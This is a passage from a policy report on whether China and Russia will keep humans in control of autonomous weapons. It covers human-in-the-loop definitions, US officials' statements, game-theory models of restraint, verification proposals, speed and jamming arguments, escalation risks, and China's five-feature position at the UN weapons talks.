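# Will China and Russia keep humans in control of AI weapons, and how the answer shapes Western policy

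## What human control means, and the argument that rivals will give it up

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned some such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments have debated for more than ten years at UN talks in Geneva whether to restrict the rest. Meanwhile, some Western defence officials have come to make what this report calls the adversary argument, which holds that China and Russia will not keep humans in control, that a military that waits for a person to approve each shot will lose to one that does not, and that Western forces must therefore be free to reduce human control too. Someone can make this argument and still believe that people ought to control the use of force.

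The merits of the argument that rivals will give up human control depend on facts about China and Russia, which may well differ from each other, and on what "human control" means. In the broad sense, it is people's ability to decide, limit or stop a weapon's use of force. They can exercise it when they design the weapon, when they deploy it and at the moment of attack. Much of the public debate concerns only control at the moment of attack, and describes it with the word "loop".

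### One drone strike, told three ways

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy tanks along a stretch of road behind the enemy's front line. The drone's camera picks up a vehicle, and the onboard software classifies it as a tank.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and waits. She checks it, perhaps against a map of friendly positions, and approves or refuses the attack. If jamming cuts the radio link before she answers, the drone does not attack.

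With a human on the loop, the drone transmits the same picture and begins its attack run, which goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Her control depends largely on how many seconds she has, how clear the picture is and how many other drones she is watching.

With a human out of the loop, the drone attacks and nobody can intervene, either because its makers fitted no communications link or because jamming has cut the link and the software carries on without it. The commander has still set limits by choosing the road, the hours and the type of target. But the person who launched the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in its report on the latest UN talks.

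Weapons of all three kinds already exist. In *Ground Robotics*, a briefing on military robots, Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire by themselves under human supervision, such as the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot missile battery. Crews sit beside these weapons and use them narrowly, to protect a ship or a base. His example of a weapon with the human out of the loop was the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. Israel has sold it to India, Turkey, South Korea and China.

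In another version of the drone strike, the operator marks the tank on her screen, and software called terminal guidance lets the drone follow it unaided over the last kilometre. This strike counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose this particular tank, even if nobody can call the drone back in the final seconds. Gunners have never been able to call back a shell either. General David Perkins, then head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, made the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), saying that once an artillery round has left the tube, he can do nothing about a school bus that drives into its path.

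The boundary is less firm than this suggests. An essay in the magazine Providence uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop means the decision to fire, but not if it means the steering. For the argument that rivals will give up human control, the choice of target matters most, but that does not settle every case. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told the same Army audience about a missile seeker that searches a few hundred square metres, picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it, and he asked whether that was meaningful human control. Because the software picks the vehicle within an area that a person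 chose, this is already an autonomous weapon system on a strict reading of the definition, though few people would worry about it unless the area were much larger.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, separate three stages of a military operation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*: the decision to start the operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Decision-support software is used in the second stage to find, rank or propose targets. People approve the targets and pass them to crews, who may use ordinary weapons. The software is therefore not a weapon system, and a strike that begins with it can still have a human in the loop.

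It is less clear how much that human contributes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that American forces used AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. The rate doesn't show how many people shared the work or how long each of them looked, and both matter for judging the human contribution.

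### A matter of degree, and sometimes of a setting

Horowitz and Kahn treat a weapon's autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. Scharre goes further and divides autonomy into three separate dimensions: the relation between person and machine (which the loop terms describe), the machine's sophistication, and the task it performs. A landmine is about as simple as a toaster, and only its task makes it alarming. A crude device may also run unsupervised while a very sophisticated one needs a person's permission to act.

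Confusing a weapon's sophistication with the degree of human control over it has consequences for policy. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, distinguished between weapons partly by their sophistication. In the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he called mines and munitions that react to a pre-programmed signature "robotic, but not intelligent". Engineers wrote and tested their rules, so they know what the weapons will do. He put weapons that learn the signature for themselves in a different class: he would let them identify a target, but a human must then decide whether to attack. This distinction is reasonable as a view about predictability but odd as a view about human control, because no human approves or supervises a seabed mine's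 attacks. When an official promises to keep humans in charge and warns that rivals will not, it is worth checking that he judges both sides by the same standard.

A weapon can also move from one category to another without any change to its hardware. Kendall had watched an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed at the source and waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he told his audience, according to Breaking Defense. The sensors, gun and aiming software stay the same, and one setting determines whether a human is in the loop. Outsiders cannot tell from a photograph or a military parade which setting a crew will use in war, and a commander can change it overnight. This is a large part of why they struggle to establish what any state does with its weapons.

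### The early American form of the argument

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set out the premise in December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He was presenting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to answer Russian and Chinese military strength with better technology and organisation instead of matching numbers. His hypothesis, as he called it in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum* (Work, 2015), was that authoritarian regimes regard people as the weak link in the machine, do not trust them, and therefore "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

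He cited two things in support. Soviet planners had conceived their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network joining sensors to guided weapons, as completely automated. And General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, had said that a fully robotised unit capable of independent operations might soon be possible. Neither is strong evidence. The Soviet example describes a design rather than a practice, from a state that had ceased to exist 24 years earlier. In the longer passage that Scharre reproduces, Gerasimov goes on to ask what means Russia should use "against a robotized enemy", so he was at least partly worrying about what other countries would build, as Work was when he quoted him.

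Despite his hypothesis about rivals, Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed. As an example of the exception, he cited Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those that will hit empty ground. He expected the American approach, in which well-trained people work with machines, to beat a fully automated force. He compared it to a 2005 chess competition in which two amateurs working with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and chess programs.

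Selva posed his "Terminator conundrum" the following month, at Brookings on 21 January 2016, and it originally had nothing to do with rivals. He asked what happens when a machine "can inflict mortal harm and is empowered by artificial intelligence", and how anybody could know with certainty what it would do. Later in the session he explained that the Pentagon tests a machine by running it until it breaks, but that nobody had yet written learning software that could report what it had learned. He wanted a national and international debate on whether to cross that line. By August, Breaking Defense had added a question about who would cross the line first, which makes the conundrum sound like a race. Those words appear to come from another answer Selva gave at Brookings, about adding mechanical parts to soldiers' bodies.

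In March 2016, Work told a Washington Post forum that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines. *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016) records his exception for things that happen faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He said other countries might go further, though his reason had shifted a little. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he thought authoritarian leaders might like autonomous weapons because they concentrate the power to act in a few hands. But a leader who wants every decision in a few hands may instead dislike a weapon that makes its own decisions. If competitors "go to Terminators" and these turn out to decide faster, Work asked in May, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" (quoted in Scharre).

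Kendall answered in August that he expected adversaries to care less about killing civilians and therefore to decide more quickly. "Others are going to do it," he said, and predicted "a fundamental disadvantage" for the United States if it did not. He questioned how long Work's confidence in human-machine teams would hold. Army leaders objected the same day, and a Pentagon spokesman then told Breaking Defense that Kendall had never suggested the department should or would change its policies or values.

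Also in August, Selva held to his position. Garamone (2017), in a reprinted report for the Pentagon's news service, quoted him as saying that the United States would not build weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction". Garamone added that an enemy need not do the same. Selva thought somebody might well try to build such a weapon and, according to the Washington Free Beacon, admitted that states would inevitably violate any convention against it.

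In a New York Times interview in October, excerpted in Robohub's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), Work was still promising that "there will always be a man in the loop" for life-and-death decisions. That promise went beyond Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. After leaving office, Work told the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

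People have since begun to assert the premise as fact rather than as a hypothesis. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose in 2026 that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a sensor that detects movement and fires a weapon automatically. The article contains no evidence that any of the four countries has this aim.

### Four claims in one argument

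The adversary argument combines four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Rivals will field less supervised weapons.
2. Those weapons will have an important military advantage.
3. Western restraint will not change what rivals do.
4. Western forces should therefore loosen their own limits.

Claims 1 and 2 are predictions, one about conduct and one about combat. Claim 3 is about cause and effect between states. Claim 4 is a recommendation, so facts about China or Russia can't establish it without some view of what Western forces may rightly do. Of the officials in 2015 and 2016, Kendall came closest to making the whole argument, but his own department disavowed the last step on his behalf.

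Claim 1 can be true while claim 4 is false. Work described one way this could happen, in which rivals automate and their weapons make fast but bad decisions and hit decoys or their own troops, so a force with people in charge does better. Unsupervised weapons may instead have an advantage, but one that is better countered than copied. A fleet facing a swarm of such drones needs jammers, decoys and fast automatic defences, and Work's exception for machine-speed attack already allowed for automatic defences. It is also possible that a rival would have held back had it not seen the West loosening its limits, in which case following claim 4 helps to make claim 1 true. And some people would reject the recommendation even if the other three claims were all correct. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary in 2016, granted that competitors did not share American values about civilian deaths and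 told reporters that this was "not something we're going to compromise".

As a hypothetical example, someone who is 90 per cent sure of claim 1, thinks claim 2 is 50 per cent likely if claim 1 is true, and thinks claim 3 is 70 per cent likely if the first two are true should think it about 32 per cent likely that all three are true (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7). A person can therefore be nearly certain about what rivals will build and still doubt the case for imitating them.

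Claim 4's recommendation could also be right even if claim 1 is wrong, which defenders of human control tend to overlook. Scharre lists two reasons to take the human out of the loop, speed and loss of communications, and a jammed radio link is a problem for a Western drone even if a human approves every enemy strike. It also matters which limits one proposes to loosen. Scharre's list of the real decisions includes whether a drone that has lost contact may attack targets of opportunity and whether it may use force to defend itself, and a person could accept one and reject the other.

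### Assuming restraint, assuming none, and planning for both

A government that is unsure about claim 1 still has to act. It could assume that its rival will be restrained, keep its own limits and spend little on defending against unsupervised weapons, but its forces will be unprepared if the rival uses such weapons. It could instead assume that the rival won't be restrained and loosen its own limits now. If the rival turns out to be restrained, the government will have given up some control over its own use of force without any military need, and may have given the rival a reason to do the same.

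A government that plans for both possibilities keeps its limits in force, builds defences against weapons without such limits, and does enough research and testing to know what it would gain or lose by changing its policy. Work described this kind of planning in 2015 when he said the defence programme looked at what potential adversaries could do, "not necessarily intentions". Melissa Flagg, a Pentagon research official, described it more closely in March 2016. In a remark Scharre quotes, she said she wanted autonomous options "on the table" and added that they did not necessarily need to be used.

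This costs money, and it also has a weakness. If a single setting separates a supervised weapon from an unsupervised one, a state that prepares the unsupervised mode but leaves it switched off will look, from outside, much like a state that means to use it. Its rival then faces the same decision with equally poor information.

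## Theory: when a rival's choice should change one's own

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. It applies to the adversary argument, that the West should loosen human control if China and Russia do. Whether the West should do so depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, and in some plausible cases the rival's choice makes no difference to what the West should do.

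### Three games

Suppose the West and one rival each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep human control over attacks or loosen it. The table gives the value to the West of each of the four outcomes in three games. The values cover everything a government might care about, including battles won, civilians killed by mistake and the risk of a wider war. The rival values the outcomes in the same way, with the roles reversed.

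| Game | Both keep control | West keeps, rival loosens | West loosens, rival keeps | Both loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unreliable weapons | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and the unreliable-weapons game, only the order of the payoffs matters for a single decision, but in the stag hunt their size matters too.

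In the prisoner's dilemma, unsupervised weapons give an advantage to whoever has them. If the rival keeps human control, the West gets a payoff of 5 by loosening its own control and 3 by keeping it. If the rival loosens control, the West gets 1 by loosening and 0 by keeping. Loosening is better for the West either way, and the same is true for the rival. Both sides therefore loosen and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping control.

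People who make the adversary argument often seem to have this game in mind, but it fits their argument badly. In a prisoner's dilemma, the West should loosen its limits even if it is certain the rival will keep its own. It gains more by loosening in that case than if the rival loosens too (2 points rather than 1). An official who believes this is the game therefore doesn't need to establish what China and Russia intend. Anyone who would gladly keep humans in control if the rivals did must have a different game in mind.

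That game is probably the stag hunt, which takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Both sides like best the outcome in which both keep control, but a side that keeps control alone does badly. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps control. Then:

- keeping control is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- loosening is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

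Keeping control is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A government should therefore keep control if it thinks the rival is 75 per cent likely to show restraint, but not if it thinks the likelihood is 60 per cent. This is the only one of the three games in which better intelligence about the rival should change the West's choice.

The threshold equals the loss from keeping control when the rival loosens it (2), divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from loosening control when the rival keeps it (1). If jammers, decoys and automatic defences raise the payoff for keeping control when the rival loosens it (from 0 to 1), the first loss falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A government with good defences therefore needs less confidence that its rival will keep control before restraint makes sense.

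Suspicion alone can also make a stag hunt fail. If two governments each see a 60 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, both will loosen control, although both would have preferred to keep it. Each will then take the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

In the unreliable-weapons game, unsupervised weapons err so often that a force does better with people in charge whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps human control, the force's payoff is 4 for keeping control and 3 for loosening it. If the rival loosens control, those payoffs fall to 2 and 1. Robert Work assumed something similar in 2015 when he expected people working with machines to beat full automation. Intelligence about the rival still helps a force decide which defences to buy, but it doesn't affect whether the force should copy the rival's choice.

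Which game applies depends on two factual questions. The first is whether the West would gain by loosening control while the rival keeps it. The second is whether the West would lose by keeping control, rather than loosening it too, if the rival loosens. If both answers are yes, the game is the prisoner's dilemma, and if both are no, it is the unreliable-weapons game. If only the second is yes, it is the stag hunt. If only the first is yes, it is chicken, in which unsupervised weapons beat supervised ones, but two unsupervised forces facing each other are so likely to start a wider war by accident that one of them would do better to keep its weapons supervised. A rival's decision to loosen control would then be a reason for the West to keep it.

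The answers may differ between an anti-ship missile and a drone that hunts infantry, and between China and Russia. The two sides may also be playing different games. If Russia's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma and the West's are those of a stag hunt, the adversary argument is valid, because Russia will loosen control whatever the West does, and the West then gets 2 if it loosens too and 0 if it doesn't.

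### Reciprocity needs a violation that somebody can see

States face each other for decades, and repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can keep humans in control as long as the other does, and loosen control for good once it catches the other cheating. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats and is caught at once gains 2 points in the first round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). A government therefore gains nothing by cheating if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before.

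Reciprocity works only if each side can tell whether the other is cooperating or defecting, a condition listed in Oye (1985), *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. With these payoffs, deterring cheating requires the chance of catching a violation in any given round to be at least (1 − w)/w, where w is the weight of each round relative to the one before. At a weight of 0.8, that is 25 per cent, so a government gains by cheating if the real chance is 10 per cent. The calculation assumes no false alarms, but a government that mistakes a supervised weapon for an unsupervised one will punish a rival that has kept its word.

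Human control is unusually hard to observe because it depends mostly on software and procedure, and a single setting can be the only difference between a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but to verify human control they would have to examine the software itself. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that no state would allow this, and that if one did, its engineers could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Michael Horowitz, who criticizes arms control as a remedy for autonomous weapons, similarly calls limits on them "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques" in Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

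Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban, so they have looked for a way round this. They propose checking attacks afterwards. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to all, which would log the data passing between the weapon and its operators. The state would keep the full record of each attack. The box would store a time stamp and a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that any later change could be detected. If another state alleged a violation, an international body could ask for the record in encrypted form and check it.

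The proposal would make cheating riskier, but it has gaps. It depends on states installing the recorders. A loitering munition flying without a radio link destroys its recorder along with itself. The log would record that an operator pressed "approve", but not whether she had time to look at the picture.

Timing also weakens reciprocity. A state can leave the unsupervised setting off through years of peace and switch it on in the first week of a war, when future cooperation matters least and retaliation in kind may come too late to make a difference. Reciprocity probably has a better chance with things outsiders can see in peacetime, such as whether a weapon has a communications link or how crews train in large exercises.

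### The security dilemma

Poor visibility also worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) uses the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to work out when states can escape it. Cooperation becomes more likely as states lose less from being exploited, gain less from exploiting others, and grow more confident that the other side will cooperate. The first two conditions change the table's payoffs, and the third changes p.

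Jervis then argued that the payoffs depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike. Software-controlled weapons make the postures hard to tell apart, since the same targeting software can guard a base or hunt vehicles. Whether these weapons favour attack is less certain. Altmann and Sauer think swarms will favour whoever strikes first, because they can come from many directions at once, but concede that the contest between drones and countermeasures is undecided.

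The security dilemma applies to states that want only to be safe but arm because they can't be sure about their neighbours. It explains less about a state that arms to take territory, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes it harder to assume that the theory fits Russia. Making a rival less secure is also not always a mistake. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's observation that a less secure rival may simply be better deterred. The harm comes when the rival responds and both end up no safer than before, or less safe.

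Altmann and Sauer expect such a response. They distinguish arms-race instability, where one side's deployment provokes another's, from crisis instability, where the weapons themselves create pressure to strike early. They argue that if one leading state deploys autonomous weapons, others will very likely follow, since the parts are sold commercially and the software is easy to copy or steal. They count ten countries with armed, remotely controlled drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and think any of them could build a crude autonomous version. This is more evidence that states could follow than that they would want to. It also weakens the case for restraint in one respect, because if the technology is that easy to get, the West can't keep it from rivals by declining to build it.

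### The argument from speed

The military case for loosening control rests mainly on speed, and it has several steps.

1. A machine can detect a threat and respond faster than a person. Altmann and Sauer put the delay of a remote link at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at up to a few minutes.
2. An attacker can exploit the difference with a saturation attack, sending more weapons at once than the defenders can handle. As a hypothetical example, an operator who needs 5 seconds to approve each shot can approve 12 in a minute. If 30 drones arrive in that minute, 18 get through.
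3. An attacker can also jam the radio link, which stops only the weapons that must ask for permission.
4. A force that waits for people will therefore lose to one that does not, and once one side automates, the other has to follow.

Steps 1 and 2 are strongest for defence against missiles, rockets and drones, where the attacker sets the pace and the defender may have only seconds to respond. Automatic defences such as Aegis and Patriot exist for this reason. Altmann and Sauer point out that these defences fire at objects rather than people and repeat a narrow set of actions. Their errors can still kill, as when a battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. But a defence that shoots down 30 incoming drones without human approval only extends what the West already does.

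Attacks on people are usually less urgent, because the attacker chooses the moment and a platoon in a treeline will rarely leave before someone can check an image. An enemy swarm is therefore a reason to build fast defences, but not to let Western drones select soldiers to kill. Scharre similarly accepts automation for the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles, but regards its spread to broader areas of war as a significant and dangerous step. Some cases fall in between, such as a system that automatically fires back at the source of incoming fire. It is defending itself, but it may also be targeting a person.

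Jamming is the better argument for loosening control over attacks. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. The argument applies only to weapons that fly into a jammed area to look for moving or hidden targets that nobody has yet seen. If an operator picks the target before the link fails, terminal guidance can finish the attack with a human still in the loop. If the target is a bridge or a parked aircraft, somebody can choose it before launch. But when the weapon has to find its own target, waiting for approval may mean not attacking at all, so keeping human control is a real military disadvantage.

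ARI's own proposal follows these distinctions fairly closely. It would have Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but would exempt time-critical defences and let commanders waive the rule. Five seconds is not long to judge whether a blurred figure is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and frequent waivers would leave the rule with little effect. Still, the proposal shows that one can accept the speed argument for missile defence without accepting it for everything else.

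Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* focuses on two properties of autonomous weapons, their faster operation and the reduced human control over choices on the battlefield. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the research centre GovAI's summary of his talk on the article, he draws on security studies and military history to ask how each property affects arms races, deterrence and escalation. This approach assumes that older weapons are a fair guide to new ones. Horowitz also treats speed as a risk to the country that uses it. In remarks reported on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's blog, *Risky Business*, he pointed out that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but may also lose faster.

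The prospect of quick defeat matters most for nuclear-armed states. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think might authorise subordinates to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning of an attack. He expects this temptation to be weaker in states that are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. He also gives the counterargument that war plans have long allowed for conventional defeat under time pressure. He writes that the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage to provide evidence for choosing between the two arguments.

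### Accidents, errors and deception

Fast weapons on both sides may trigger each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine two rival swarms close together during a political crisis. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, or takes evasive action that the other side's software mistakes for an attack. Neither side could have tested for this, since rivals don't run their weapons software against each other in peacetime.

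Their evidence comes from outside war. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading, stopped. No authority above states could stop two armies in the same way. During the Cold War people provided that check. Early-warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds, and once a training tape, for signs of nuclear attack, but officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check and found the mistake.

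These examples show that automatic systems can interact in ways their designers didn't foresee, but not how often armed systems would do so, and the mispriced book harmed nobody. The danger Altmann and Sauer describe also arises only when both sides have such weapons. In the table, it lowers the payoff when both sides loosen control. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1 in the stag hunt, the threshold for keeping control drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If it falls below 0, keeping control is better whatever the rival does.

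Weapons without human supervision may also perform badly. ARI warns that software trained on examples can give confident but wrong answers in places unlike those in its training data, such as when a program trained on aerial pictures of Houston is used in Germany or Russia. Rajan (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, likewise counts poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings as a threat to military effectiveness.

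Software can become more reliable, so warnings about its immaturity quickly go out of date. Deception is likely to remain a problem for longer because enemies adapt. They can corrupt the software's training data, disguise a truck, or find the pattern that makes the software identify a school bus as a launcher. Relying on unsupervised weapons gives enemies a reason to look for such tricks, and a trick that works on one drone may work on thousands running the same program.

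Human supervision only partly solves the problem. People under time pressure tend to accept what a machine tells them, a habit called automation bias, and ARI thinks human-on-the-loop supervision often becomes rubber-stamping. Horowitz notes that tired and frightened soldiers also make mistakes. The unreliable-weapons game applies only if the machine errs often and the supervisor catches enough of the errors to justify the delay. Nobody has published a comparison that tests this under battlefield conditions, and it would have to be repeated as the software changed.

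Some opponents of autonomous weapons reach the same ranking by counting other risks. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. A government that agreed, and counted those risks as its own, would keep humans in control even without a treaty. Sauer still wants international regulation, as he and Altmann did in 2017. That makes sense if he expects governments to be tempted by a private advantage (the prisoner's dilemma) or to fear being the only one to hold back (the stag hunt).

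Horowitz is less worried that states will give up control lightly. He argues that militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to decide when a war escalates, so both have reasons to test new software and keep control of it. He makes this argument about nuclear forces, where caution is greatest, and it probably applies less to cheap drones. It also assumes that a military looks for faults in its own weapons and reports them to superiors. He says most countries are unlikely to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms if this would weaken their control, but he makes an exception for Russia, which he calls "admittedly a large caveat".

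### Racing without an arms race

Scharre thinks "arms race", the usual name for this competition, is the wrong one. He uses the definition in a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, that two or more rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in a race is above 10 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even if it had doubled that sum in a year, its total spending would have grown by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is now old. A definition based on spending will also miss a contest in cheap software, as Scharre in effect accepts. He sees a security dilemma in which states compete over the speed of their weapons and may also rush them into service before testing them properly.

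His example of a rush is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. No foreign competitor was involved, so the case shows that deadlines alone can make a careful military skip tests, and a race would add to the pressure.

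*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

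If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity in the two-team case eliminates the risk. If two teams at full enmity can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead.

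The percentages can't be applied to weapons, because the model has one finishing line and one winner, and its disaster is equally bad for everyone. Armies compete without end, and a faulty drone does most of its harm locally. The mechanism, in which hostile rivals cut precautions when doing so gives them a lead, may well still apply. The result about information covers only knowledge of a rival's capability, which a parade of new drones supplies. But knowing that the rival keeps people in control would make restraint easier in a stag hunt.

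Scharre is certain that Russia and China care less than the United States about ethics, safety and international law, though he offers no evidence for this in the article. He doesn't conclude that the United States should copy them. He expects well-tested weapons that do what their commanders intend to be an advantage in the long run, and he advises governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it may encourage others to take shortcuts. Publicly calling limits on autonomous weapons naive may have the same effect, because rivals hear it too. In the stag hunt above, a rival that had put the chance of Western restraint at 70 per cent would need to lower its estimate by only a few points before loosening became its better choice.

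## Official statements and votes: what China and Russia have committed to

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts certain weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. They leave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). China and Russia have given most of their views on autonomous weapons there, and both say that people must stay in control.

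A promise like this should only slightly raise a Western government's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep humans in control. Suppose that estimate starts at 50 per cent. A state that intends to keep humans in control might make the promise 90 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't might still make it 80 per cent of the time, because the promise earns goodwill and nobody can check it. The promise should then raise the estimate only to 53 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.85).

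A promise to give up a particular weapon that the state would otherwise want is better evidence. If a restrained state would make that promise 60 per cent of the time and an unrestrained one 10 per cent, the estimated chance that the state is restrained rises from 50 to 86 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.35). These figures are invented, but in the stag hunt, where keeping humans in control makes sense only if that chance is above two-thirds, only this one of the two promises would change the government's decision. It is therefore useful to ask which weapons each Chinese or Russian commitment would rule out.

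### China's five features

China divides autonomous weapons into two classes. It would ban those it calls unacceptable and regulate the rest so that people stay involved to an "appropriate" degree. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, analyses this position in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). According to a working paper that China submitted in 2022, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these features at once:

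1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene while it operates.
3. Nobody can terminate its operation.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

China had put forward much the same list in 2018, when its delegation also called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them.

A hypothetical loitering munition has no radio link. A commander launches it towards 20 square kilometres of countryside behind the front, with instructions to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds within an hour. The human is out of the loop, and people who make the adversary argument have roughly this weapon in mind.

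| Feature | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes. The warhead can kill a vehicle's crew. |
| Fully autonomous | Yes. Nobody can intervene after launch. |
| Impossible to terminate | Arguably. Nobody can recall it, but it destroys itself when the hour is up. |
| Indiscriminate | No. It looks for armoured vehicles, though it may mistake a bus for one. |
| Uncontrolled evolution | No. Its software stays the same after launch. |

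China's ban would cover only weapons with all five features, so it would not cover this munition or even a much worse one. If the commander removed the target filter and told the munition to attack anything warm, its effects would be indiscriminate and its use would be illegal under existing law, but the ban would still not apply because the munition would lack the fifth feature.

A designer can escape the ban by leaving out any one of the five features. No sensible commander wants two of them anyway, because a weapon that can't be switched off or that evolves uncontrollably endangers his own troops. China would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting its own ban. Mako similarly calls the line remarkably narrow, finds it unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions, and notes that it leaves out many weapons that China is developing.

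China says that weapons in the second class need appropriate human involvement, which might still restrict the munition, but it has not said what counts as appropriate. Mako thinks China's wording fits a human on the loop better than a person approving every attack. Beijing could require a working radio link, which would rule the munition out, or it could decide that the commander was sufficiently involved when he chose the area, the hour and the type of target. Until "appropriate" has an agreed meaning, nobody can show that China has broken its commitment.

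China also says it supports a binding treaty, on a condition. In 2024 it wanted one "when conditions are ripe", and in October 2025 it said much the same to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. States would first have to agree on which weapons the treaty covers. That is reasonable to settle before negotiating, but the condition also lets China decide when conditions are ripe.

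### Broader promises from Beijing

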